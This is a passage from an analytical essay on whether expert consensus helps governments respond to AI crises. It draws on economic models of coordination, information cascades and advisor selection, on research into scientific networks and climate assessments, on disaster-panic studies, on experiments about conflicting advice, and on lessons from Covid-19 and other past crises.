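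Morris and Shin use this to explain why markets react strongly when central bankers state the obvious. They also note that a conference call with hundreds of traders moves markets more than separate calls with the same content. By the same reasoning, an AI safety institute would achieve less by privately briefing 20 ministries on a dangerous model than by holding one press conference, even if the briefings were more detailed.

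But an announcement doesn't guarantee the better outcome. Once public information is precise enough, an institution with a strength of 0.5 may survive, but one with a strength of 0.8, which was safe before, may fall. The outcome depends on shared expectations. A scientific panel can tell the whole world how serious a risk is, but people also need to know what everyone else will do about it. Public signals can also lower welfare, for example when they are wrong and people follow them anyway.

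Surviving a run is also a public signal. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can run on an institution repeatedly, and everyone can see when it survives, so they learn that it isn't very weak. Nobody runs again until enough new private information arrives, so calm periods alternate with dangerous ones even if the institution itself never changes. The institution's strength may determine whether it eventually falls without determining when.

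This kind of reassurance is probably weaker for AI. Angeletos and colleagues find that people learn less from an institution's survival when its strength can change in ways they can't observe. A company that got through a scandal over last year's AI model has shown investors little about how it would cope with a scandal over a much more capable one.

### Is AI this kind of game?

Everyone in the threshold game wants to do what the others do. That seems to describe lenders and customers in a crisis fairly well, but it fits companies deciding how fast to develop AI less well. The calculation for a joint slowdown assumed that only participants would benefit, but a company that kept racing while its rivals slowed down might gain the most.

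*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI development in this way, as a choice between restraint and advance in which each actor's acceleration puts pressure on the rest. In a game like that, an announcement doesn't help. But the paper treats laboratories, universities, open-source communities and states as one group, and acknowledges that they may not all face the same payoffs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that researchers have focused too much on winner-takes-all races. Shared safety tests, or a scheme to share extraordinary AI profits more widely, could make cooperation worthwhile. Whether expert consensus could help slow AI down therefore depends partly on institutions that have nothing to do with expertise.

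The threshold game also has a huge number of small players, whereas a few companies and two governments dominate advanced AI. Morris and Shin note that when one large player faces many small ones, the outcome can depend on who is better informed. A small group can also talk before acting, which a crowd of depositors cannot do.

Morris and Shin study when communication helps, using a model in which two investors tell each other what they have seen and then decide whether to invest. If neither gains from the other's investment in itself, they can be honest and reach the best result. If each gains a little whenever the other invests, regardless of its own choice, each has a reason to overstate the project's prospects, and full honesty breaks down. AI companies have a similar problem, since each gains when a rival slows down and so has a reason to exaggerate the danger when talking to that rival.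 This is a good argument for an outside panel, whose members can be believed because they don't profit from the answer. The UN panel only partly meets this standard, since one of its members is a Google DeepMind executive.

Public signals can come from markets as well as experts, because everyone can see a share price fall. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* points out that market prices turn private information into public information, so more than one outcome may be possible even if no official says anything. A fall in the share prices of listed AI companies could coordinate a run long before a scientific panel met.

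### Copying other governments

People can also go wrong together when nobody gains from matching the others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens through information cascades, in which people ignore their own evidence and copy those who decided earlier. Copying can be rational even though the resulting choice is often wrong.

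Suppose an AI tool for reading medical scans is accused of a dangerous fault, and health ministries decide one after another whether to suspend it. Before any testing, the tool is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each ministry runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time. Each also sees what earlier ministries decided, but not their test results. The tool is in fact safe.

1. The first ministry gets a wrong result and suspends the tool.
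2. The second ministry's test shows that the tool is safe. It can tell that the first ministry's test showed the opposite, so the evidence is evenly balanced. It tosses a coin and suspends.
3. The third ministry's test also shows that the tool is safe. But two ministries have suspended it, and that is more likely to mean two bad results than one bad result and a coin toss. Taking everything into account, the third ministry puts the chance that the tool is dangerous at 57%, and suspends.
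4. The fourth ministry realises that the third would have suspended whatever its test showed. It has learned nothing from the third ministry's decision, so it is in the same position and does the same, as does every ministry after it.

Every later ministry would ban a safe tool because of one bad test and one coin toss. At this level of accuracy, about 25% of cascades end up wrong. A ministry that trusted only its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others hardly helps. If eleven ministries published their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

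To an outsider, a cascade looks like a consensus. Forty governments may have taken the same step, but only the first two or three acted on evidence, and the rest followed them. Publishing the evidence would solve this problem even if experts disagreed about it, so cascades are a better argument for evidence synthesis than for consensus formation.

Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal less informative than one person's private evidence can break a cascade, even after millions have joined it. In one of their examples, a thousand people decide in turn, using tests that are right 75% of the time. Without public information, they end up in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public release, and to 98% with an average of ten. A steady flow of modest findings can therefore help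 a lot. But a vague report released before anyone has decided can make some people worse off, because the early decisions then reveal less about what the deciders know.

The order in which people decide also matters. If the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies that decision and their own evidence is lost. It can be better for the best-informed person to decide last, although the model gives no reason to expect they would. An AI safety institute with the best testers in the world might do more good by publishing its raw results than by being the first to recommend a ban.

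Real governments are less likely to fall into this trap than those in the model. They can ask each other for reasons and can restrict a tool instead of banning it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 study showing that people who can choose from a continuous range of actions usually converge on the right one. Governments also differ in what they want, so one that values medical innovation highly may not copy a cautious neighbour. The model fits best in the first hours of a shock, when other governments' decisions are public but their reasons are not.

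### Choosing the expert who suits you

Ministers can also choose whom to listen to, and this isn't necessarily dishonest. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that a rational decision maker may seek out advice that leans her way, even if she doesn't value bias for its own sake. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on this with a model of how a policy maker picks an adviser.

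Suppose a minister is deciding whether to approve an AI system for hospitals. The unknown part of its benefit is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10, and she adds 2 because she likes innovation. An adviser knows the true figure but tells her only whether to approve the system.

A strong sceptic, who subtracts 7 where she adds 2, will say no whenever the figure is below 7. When he says no, the figure is −1.5 on average, and adding her 2 brings it above zero. She will approve the system whatever he says, so there is no point in asking him. An adviser who shares her enthusiasm says no only when the figure is below −2. The figure is then −6 on average, which is low enough to change her mind, so she has an honest reason for picking the like-minded adviser.

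Needing parliament's approval can lead a minister to choose a more moderate adviser. Letterie and Swank find that if parliament is firmly against her project, she will prefer an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's, because a known enthusiast's support would not persuade it. Emergency powers that let her act without parliament's approval would remove this incentive just when the stakes are highest.

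Politicians can also have less honest reasons for choosing an adviser. *Don't blame me* (Fishman and Klunover, 2023) models a politician who can choose an independent expert, whose advice voters will see, or a loyal one, whose advice can stay hidden and who can take the blame if things go badly. Consulting more people doesn't always help. In a model by Park and Squintani (2025), a leader sometimes does better to drop a friendly adviser, because that keeps a better-informed but biased one truthful.

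If experts disagree and every option has respected scientists behind it, a minister can find one who supports whatever she already wanted to do, and the public can't easily tell whether she chose well. A published consensus wouldn't stop her from picking a dissenter, but parliament and the press would know she had done so.

The models of advice fit AI badly in one respect. In Letterie and Swank's model, the advisers all know the true answer and differ only in what they want. No adviser knows whether people could control a superintelligence, and Koçak and colleagues found that people who argue about such risks differ mostly over causes and forecasts. A minister who picks a like-minded AI expert may learn nothing, because the expert has no hidden knowledge to share and makes the same guess she does.

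## Can a consensus do harm?

A published consensus makes it harder for a minister to quietly pick the expert who suits her, but an error in a report that everyone reads can mislead them all at once. Experts who work hard to agree may also drop ideas and warnings that turn out to matter.

### Relying too much on one report

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want to act on the facts but also to act like everyone else. They choose from a continuous range of actions, unlike people in the threshold game, who either run or stay. The model always has exactly one outcome, and the question is how close it comes to the truth.

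Suppose a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks forces thousands of companies to decide what share of their computer systems to take offline. The right share is the same for all of them, but nobody knows it. Each company's own estimate is typically off by 5.8 percentage points, and an official report is typically off by 10. Each private estimate is therefore three times as precise as the report, so a company that cared only about accuracy would give the report a weight of 25%.

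Companies also dislike standing out, since customers and insurers compare them with their rivals. Let *r* be the strength of this motive, from 0 for a company that cares only about the facts to 1 for a company that cares only about matching the others. If the report has precision *a* and the private estimates have precision *b*, each company gives the report a weight of

*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))

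With *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *r* = 0.75, this comes to 57%, more than twice what the report deserves.

Companies do this because the report is their best guide to what the others will do. Suppose a company's own estimate of the right share of systems to take offline is 30% and the report's is 20%. The company's best guess is then 27.5%. The other companies have read the same report, so it expects their best guesses to average 25.6%, and it thinks they expect one another's to average about 24.2%. Each of these figures is closer to the report's than the last. The company ends up taking 24.3% of its systems offline.

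Without the report, the companies would typically miss the right share by 5.8 points. If they weighted the report by its accuracy, they would miss by 5.0. With the weight they actually give it, they miss by 6.2, so the report increases their error even though everyone has acted sensibly.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that making a report more accurate lowers welfare only if *r* is above 0.5 and the report is less than an eighth as precise as people's own estimates, which means its typical error is more than 2.8 times as large as theirs. The limit is an eighth when *r* is 0.75, and for any other value of *r* the report has to be even less precise. Svensson considers this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any private firm.

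The report on cyberattacks is a third as precise as the companies' estimates. That is precise enough for improvements to help, but the report is still worse than no report. Svensson also derived the higher threshold a report must exceed to be worth publishing. With *r* at 0.75, it must be more than half as precise as private estimates. A report that is equally precise is always worth publishing, and here it would cut the typical error to 4.8 points. Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in a reply in the same issue of the journal. They added that the threshold can be quite high, since it approaches the precision of private estimates as *r* approaches 1.

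Whether a consensus on AI does harm depends largely on how much its readers already know. A health ministry that has never tested an AI system knows far less than a scientific panel, so it risks little by trusting the panel too much. A company with months of data on its own model may know more than the panel, and could do harm by playing down that data to stay in line with its rivals. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly governments and AI companies want to match each other. They probably want to most in a crisis, when a minister who errs alone gets the blame.

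The model also assumes that matching has no value to society, because whatever one company gains by staying close to the others, another loses. *Interest Rate Signals and Central Bank Transparency* calls the result fragile partly for this reason. But if 20 governments need compatible emergency rules, matching is useful to society, so a strong pull towards one public report is partly a benefit.

A more worrying case for AI is when everybody already shares a mistake. In an example by Morris and colleagues, each person's estimate contains some of the same error, because a flawed conventional wisdom has taken hold. A central bank has two equally accurate sources, one with the shared error and one without. If it pools them, its report has half the error variance of either source. But when *r* is 0.5, people end up further from the truth than if the bank had published only the independent source,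 with an average squared error of 0.39 against 0.35, because the pooled report repeats a mistake they have already made. The result depends on how much of the shared error the bank has picked up. Svensson prefers to assume half as much, and pooling is then clearly better, with an error of 0.20.

An AI panel that relies on the same popular benchmarks as everyone else could have this problem, and it would do better to run some tests of its own. Morris and colleagues warn that the better a central bank is at shaping the market's beliefs, the more the information it gets from the market reflects the bank's own views. Similarly, a panel that surveys experts who have all read its last report may mistake its own influence for confirmation.

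Rushing makes these problems worse. Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly figures were making markets too volatile. A panel that publishes a verdict on a new AI model within days faces the same choice between speed and accuracy.

### Settling too early

Scientists have to test an idea to get evidence about it, and they tend to stop testing ideas they no longer believe in. Because of this, sharing results quickly can lead a whole field to drop a good idea, as Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*.

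In Zollman's example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with a familiar one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour it try it, and the other two use the familiar one, which gives no evidence about the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both trials give slight evidence against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

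When all four share their results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and the mistake becomes permanent. This has a 16% chance of happening. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 56%. She would have run another trial and might have discovered the mistake.

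Zollman simulated small groups of researchers thousands of times. Groups arranged in a circle, where each researcher saw only their two neighbours' results, reached the right answer more often than groups where everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. This looks like a serious objection to any process that gathers the world's AI experts and gets them to agree.

The objection is much weaker under other assumptions. In Zollman's simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%, a difference that is extremely hard to detect. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other values. For ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage falls below two percentage points when the better option succeeds 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. Larger groups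 also gain little from isolation. Even with Zollman's original success rates, 100 fully connected researchers were right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while 100 in a circle were always right but took 1,977 rounds. Hardly any government in a crisis would wait about a hundred times as long for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

Less communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data and nearly equal options. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies for those cases. A few stubborn researchers can keep testing the unpopular idea, or the field can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. They also cite a model in which well-connected groups do better when some participants are biased and only want to win others over. This matters for AI because the field depends heavily on industry money.

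History offers less support for Zollman than philosophers used to think. Their favourite example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, because his method could not detect them. On the usual account, his study led doctors to abandon the correct theory, that bacteria cause most ulcers, for about thirty years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Of 162 papers, 145 mentioned acid and only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Palmer's study could hardly have made doctors abandon a theory that almost nobody was working on. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better example will be easy to find, since a widely read mistake also has more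 readers who might spot it.

Some parts of AI research do resemble the hard cases. Few people work on how to control AI systems more capable than humans, the evidence is indirect, and it is hard to tell whether one method is slightly better than another. An official list of research priorities, such as the Singapore Consensus, could do harm in this field if funders treated everything missing from it as a dead end. Economic research based on payroll data from millions of workers is less like the hard cases, and economists have little to gain from hiding results from each other.

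Zollman's model is about which ideas scientists test, and governments can act on the leading view while paying for tests of its rivals. Delaying consensus can also do harm. Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the arrangements that keep unpopular ideas alive can stop scientists from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

### What a consensus leaves out

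The best-known complaint about scientific consensus concerns sea levels. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, objected that this range left out the possibility that the ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica would slide into the ocean much faster. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

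The IPCC's scientists knew that their models couldn't reproduce the rapid ice-sheet changes satellites had recently observed, so they had no number to agree on. According to excerpts published by Grist, the 2007 summary gave a narrower range for sea-level rise than the 2001 assessment, and the top of the range was lower. It also dropped an earlier estimate of West Antarctica's longer-term contribution. A policymaker who compared the two summaries would have concluded that scientists had become more certain and less worried, when they had actually learned that their models were missing something important.

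Oppenheimer and colleagues saw the same pattern in the history of the ozone layer. From 1974 onwards, nearly all the models scientists used to project its decline left out certain chemical reactions that most researchers had discounted. A few scientists worried about the omission, but official assessments played it down. In 1985 researchers reported a huge seasonal hole over Antarctica, which the missing reactions turned out to explain.

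In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), Solomon, Alley and other leading IPCC scientists called the criticism misleading and pointed out that the summary did mention faster ice loss in words. Oppenheimer and colleagues answered that a qualification in the text doesn't make up for a range of numbers in a prominent table. Their argument is stronger, because a coastal planner needs a height for a sea wall and will probably take it from the table.

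It is less clear that consensus was to blame. The climate scientist James Hansen thought that a general "scientific reticence" kept researchers from speaking plainly about the danger. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) proposed that a panel of leading scientists hear the evidence and quickly publish a plain report. If reticence is common among individual scientists, asking them one by one won't overcome it, but a panel told to examine the worst case might.

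Bommasani applies the complaint to AI and notes that extreme risks are where AI experts disagree most. A panel that publishes only what all its members accept will therefore tend to leave out the subject on which governments most need advice. Summary numbers can also hide disagreement. If nine of ten experts put the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 40%, the median is 1% and the average is about 5%. A minister who sees only those two figures won't know that someone on the panel is very alarmed. The tenth expert may be a crank, or may be the only one who has studied that kind of failure. The minister can't begin to find out which unless the panel publishes the full range of estimates and the reasons behind them.

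A panel can't give every frightening idea equal space. The ice-sheet warning deserved a place in the table because it came with a physical mechanism and observations that the models couldn't explain. A similar rule might work for AI. A panel would report an extreme possibility, even without an agreed probability, if someone could describe how it would happen and point to an early sign of it in existing systems.

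Oppenheimer and colleagues also suggested short reports on particular dangers, perhaps by competing teams of experts. Bommasani is wary of parallel efforts to form a consensus because they could divide the field. Both may be right, but about different questions. Two teams would mostly cause confusion if they disagreed about how to count AI incidents, but if they disagreed about whether an AI system could escape human control, they would give governments a fair picture of what experts know.

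### Waiting for agreement as a way to delay

A company that wants to avoid regulation can ask governments to wait until the experts agree. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that this is an old tactic. They compare today's calls for evidence-based AI policy with the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries used similar language to delay regulation. They value evidence, but they think too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are new or hard to measure will always have less evidence behind them. A company could also withhold its own data and then cite the lack of data as a reason to wait.

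Casper and his co-authors propose that governments should first make rules that produce evidence. Their 15 goals include registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. This is a good answer to the evidence dilemma, though such rules impose some burden, and opponents may suspect that tougher rules will follow.

The tobacco comparison has limits. By the mid-1960s the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was strong, and cigarette companies were disputing a conclusion that most experts had reached. AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk even when they have no commercial interest in the answer, so someone who asks for more evidence may sincerely want it.

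A demand for consensus can also work against industry. A determined minority of worried experts could keep the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence in place for decades by withholding their agreement. In both cases the demand helps whoever prefers the current situation, so it is worth asking what would happen while everyone waits for the experts to agree.

Some critics think scientists should stop trying to speak with one voice. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued in *The voice of science: let's agree to disagree*, a 2011 column in *Nature*, that science would serve politics better by setting out the widest range of plausible interpretations. Andy Stirling, another science policy scholar, argued in *Keep it complex* (2010) that expert advice should be "plural and conditional", meaning that experts should offer several reasonable recommendations and explain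 which assumptions lead to each. He cites, for example, research on the harms of energy technologies, in which individual studies gave narrow ranges but together supported no clear conclusion.

A minister who receives four respectable recommendations may choose the one she wanted anyway. Stirling answers that conditional advice exposes her choice. If experts say that approving an AI tool makes sense only if hospitals can detect its errors within a day, then to approve it she has to defend in public the assumption that they can. In a bare consensus, the experts would have left that assumption unstated. But conditional advice is slow to read and easy to misquote, so it works poorly in the first hours of a shock unless she has seen it beforehand.

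### When agreement is a sign of truth

*When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (Miller, 2013) proposes three conditions for outsiders to treat a consensus as knowledge rather than mere agreement. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their words. Different kinds of evidence must seem to support the conclusion. And the experts must be varied enough that a common interest or prejudice is unlikely to explain their agreement.

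The view that AI has not caused mass unemployment so far meets these conditions well. American payroll records, official statistics and Danish registers all fit it, as do the views of economists who expect large losses later. Forecasts of when machines will outperform humans meet them poorly. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave very different dates in answer to two similar questions, so they were probably not all thinking of the same event. Many forecasters also rely on the same few benchmarks, so their agreement may amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

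In *Three criteria for consensus conferences*, Stegenga (2016) argues that experts who meet to weigh conflicting evidence should consider all the available evidence, judge it by several standards, and narrow the differences between their assessments. He found that such meetings manage the first two more easily than the third. A panel on AI may struggle even with the first, because it can't consider test results that companies keep private.

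Bommasani draws on this literature to argue that a consensus on AI policy should come from a process that is open to a wide range of scientists and free from outside coercion. His own candidate is the NeurIPS conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. Its obvious weakness by that standard is that it depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and industry is well represented in its leadership. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a conference can keep a reviewer away from a colleague's paper but can't exclude everyone with ties to the AI industry from a discussion of AI regulation.

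Beatty and Moore, in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), reject unanimity as a standard. If the public trusts scientists only when they all agree, scientists have a reason to hide their disagreements, and the public learns less. In their view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, which improves when it includes a minority that the others can't simply dismiss. The group can adopt a position that some members still think is wrong, as long as those members accept that they had a fair hearing.

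An outsider can check this without understanding the science by asking the dissenters whether the panel understood and answered their argument. If they say it did, the panel's conclusion deserves more trust, even though they still disagree with it. If a panel has no dissenters on a question that divides the rest of the field, the outsider should find out how it chose its members.

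## What do earlier crises show about panic and policy errors?

Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) recount in *Metaphors Matter* that American disaster research began in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when federal agencies wanted to know whether the public would panic after a nuclear attack. Researchers have since studied hundreds of floods, fires, earthquakes and accidents, and found that the public rarely panics. This weakens the case for seeking an expert consensus in order to prevent panic.

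### How people behave in disasters

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001), by a sociologist who helped found the Disaster Research Center, describes a case from Sweden. A radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about a nuclear accident that had sent radioactive clouds over the south of the country. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. A later survey of the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

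Real disasters give better evidence than the fake one in Sweden, which so few Swedes believed. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, reports Quarantelli's view that nearly 700 field studies had found only a handful of marginal cases of panic. Clarke also recounts a 1977 fire at a Kentucky supper club that killed 165 people. Customers queued calmly at the exits, and even when smoke and flames reached them, few did worse than scream or push. Clarke thinks more of them would have lived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner.

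These researchers mostly use "panic" to mean wild flight or a loss of self-control. They say less about quieter mistakes made out of fear, such as driving a long way to avoid flying. They have also mostly studied local disasters that people could see, and an AI shock might be neither local nor visible. Still, crowds mostly did not panic in this sense during earthquakes and bombing raids, so anyone who expects them to panic over AI needs a reason to think it will be different.

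### Officials who expect panic

A false belief that the public will panic can cause harm. Tierney and her co-authors cite research showing that officials who fear panic may delay warnings and withhold information about a danger. Clarke reports that during the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the plant's operator failed to tell even government officials how serious the situation was, because it wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern".

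Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is a more serious example. The media reported murders and child rape in the stadium where survivors were sheltering, but the reports later proved groundless. The authorities moved emergency workers from saving lives to enforcing the law and imposed a curfew, which probably made it harder for neighbours to help each other. Tierney and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they had no count of the resulting deaths. But they show convincingly that officials acted on a shared but false picture of the public, and that few of the reporters who spread it had seen any violence themselves.

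In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) distinguish between elites who fear panic, elites who cause it and elites who panic themselves, drawing on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive", which is fair, since nobody has counted how often officials panic. Critics can also easily use hindsight to label any decision they dislike as panic.

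This research implies that governments should use a consensus on AI to tell people early what is known and what they can do, rather than to keep them calm. A government that tries to keep the public calm may hide a frightening test result or press its scientists to sound more certain than they are. The research also counts against putting one commander in charge of everything. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) lists as myths both public panic and the idea that command-and-control hierarchies manage disasters best.

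### Where runs are the exception

Quarantelli leaves financial panics to economists, but disaster research may help explain why they happen. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people panic only when four conditions occur together: they expect to be trapped, the ways out are closing fast, flight seems to be the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. A flood or an earthquake rarely meets all four, but a run on a bank without deposit insurance meets them quite well, because each withdrawal leaves less for those who wait.

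In September 2008, a small investment in one failing bank was enough to start a run on the Reserve Primary Fund, an American fund that many investors considered as safe as a bank account. The fund had put just over 1% of its money into the debt of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Within two days of Lehman's failure, investors asked to withdraw about $40 billion of the fund's roughly $62 billion, and the run spread to similar funds. Withdrawals slowed after the US Treasury guaranteed those funds, and the Treasury never had to pay out.

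Shoppers similarly rushed to buy toilet paper in March 2020. Buying an extra pack today is sensible for someone who expects empty shelves tomorrow, but the shelves will empty if millions of households each buy a little extra. An AI-assisted attack on banks could set off a similar rush for cash, and a government guarantee would again do more to stop it than agreement among scientists would.

### What conflicting advice does to people

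Even if disagreement among experts doesn't cause panic, it might still do damage by making people distrust good advice. Psychologists have tested this by comparing the uncertainty when two sources agree on a vague answer with the uncertainty when they give precise answers that conflict.

In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found across three studies that people generally prefer vague sources that agree with each other over precise sources that conflict, and that they consider the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspect a source is incompetent or dishonest, and that it forces them to disagree with somebody, whereas they can accept a vague answer without taking sides.

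Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the effect in *Conflictive Uncertainty* by asking 100 British and American adults to imagine decisions about a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. Some participants read two bloggers who both put the chance of a good result at 30% to 70%. Others read one blogger who put it at 30% and another who put it at 70%. On a credibility scale from 0 to 100, the bloggers who gave the same range averaged 41 and those who conflicted averaged 24. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations (*d*), which psychologists usually count as large.

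Choices changed less than trust did. On average, participants considered an option with vague sources as good as a known 45% chance of success, and one with conflicting sources as good as a known 38% chance.

In a second experiment with 195 people, Zhu's team described the sources as doctors or politicians, or gave no description. Disagreement between sources lowered their credibility in every group, with an effect size (*d*) between about 0.5 and 0.7. But doctors who contradicted each other scored higher for credibility (51) than politicians who agreed (41). And 36% of participants trusted the conflicting sources at least as much as the vague ones.

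Conflict between sources also affects choices less reliably when the news is bad. Smithson found that people strongly disliked conflict when the possible outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. When a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred conflict, perhaps because at least one source offered some hope. Their judgements of credibility did not depend on the outcome in this way. A frightening disclosure about AI is closer to the bad-news case, so disagreement might hurt scientists' reputations more than it changes what people do.

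Another complication is that people rarely get to compare vague information with conflicting information. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants overwhelmingly chose a vague gamble over an otherwise identical conflicting one. But when they weighed either kind of gamble against a smaller certain reward, their attitudes to vagueness and conflict were indistinguishable. Zhu and colleagues did find a difference in choices between people who had each seen only one kind, so it remains unclear whether people treat the two differently when they can't compare them directly.

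Surveys agree with the experiments but can't show cause. *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers* links exposure to contradictory dietary advice in Britain to confusion and, through confusion, to a backlash against dietary advice. People with a stronger backlash also ate fewer fruits and vegetables. But people who already distrust nutritionists may notice disagreements among them more. In *Perceptions of adult Arkansans regarding trusted sources of information*, participants who distrusted Covid-19 information complained that it was contradictory and that it kept changing.

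That second complaint is a reason for experts not to hide their doubts. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues had 328 British adults read a made-up government announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups were equally trusting at first. After they learned that the most reliable research put the figure closer to 40%, trust in the official and willingness to be vaccinated both fell more in the group that had read the single figure (*d* = 0.34 for each).

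However, the confident version was also more optimistic. It promised that restrictions would end, while the other version only expressed hope that they would, so participants may have been reacting to the broken promise more than to the false precision. Even so, admitting doubt did not reduce trust in the official at the start. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, which includes an experiment with 2,928 unvaccinated British adults, supports the same conclusion. A panel that agrees on an honest range should therefore lose little trust by publishing it, and will be in a better position if the facts change.

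### What telling people about a consensus does

In the largest relevant experiment, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Veckalov and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 online participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The message changed participants' estimates of scientific agreement much more than their own beliefs about climate change.

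| What the researchers measured | Effect of the consensus message (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. A second version of the message added that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, and it did no better. These were convenience samples. Most participants had degrees and already guessed that about 85% of scientists agreed, which left little room for improvement. Some studies, mostly American, have found effects on support for action. Encouragingly, the message did not backfire among people on the political right or those who distrusted climate scientists. They corrected their estimates more than others did, probably because they started further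 from the truth.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two similar experiments about AI, in which consensus messages increased people's support for it. The messages worked more through hope among people who thought scientists could work together effectively, and more through beliefs among those who didn't. This is some evidence that a consensus can affect support for a technology, but supporting socially beneficial AI is much easier than accepting an emergency measure that requires people to give something up.

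AI scientists may also have less influence than climate scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025, in which AI scientists were trusted less than both climate scientists and scientists in general.

None of these experiments tests whether a consensus changes what ministers do. Past crises are the better guide here.

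### Three crises compared

| | Covid-19, early 2020 | Financial crisis, 2007–2009 | Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts said | British advisers wanted to slow the virus, not stop it; leading health agencies advised healthy people not to wear masks | Most saw little danger to the wider economy until 2008 | Germany's reactor experts judged its plants sturdier than Fukushima's |
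| Who coordinated | The World Health Organization (WHO), which could not compel governments | Central banks and finance ministries, then the G20 group of large economies | Each government acted alone |
| What went wrong | Late action, and confident advice that officials had to reverse | A missed danger, then improvised rescues | Closed reactors, partly replaced by coal and gas |

Disagreement caused some delay in the response to Covid-19. The WHO's emergency committee split on 22 and 23 January 2020 over whether to declare an international emergency, and the WHO declared one a week later. But many governments did little in the weeks after that, so an earlier declaration might not have changed much.

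Britain's worst error in the Covid-19 pandemic, its slow and gradual approach in early March 2020, was one on which ministers and scientists agreed. Two parliamentary committees reported in October 2021 that official advisers had proposed the approach and ministers had accepted it, and they blamed groupthink for the failure to challenge it. Officials had also wrongly assumed that people would put up with a lockdown only briefly. Disaster researchers describe a similar mistake, in which officials expect the public to behave worse than it does.

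Slow data made the error harder to see. On 13 March the government's scientific advisers realised that their figures were five to seven days old and that Britain had more cases than they had thought. When infections double every three days, the true number is about five times the figure from a week ago. Britain locked down on 23 March. The country's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48% of them, though this estimate comes from a model and is uncertain.

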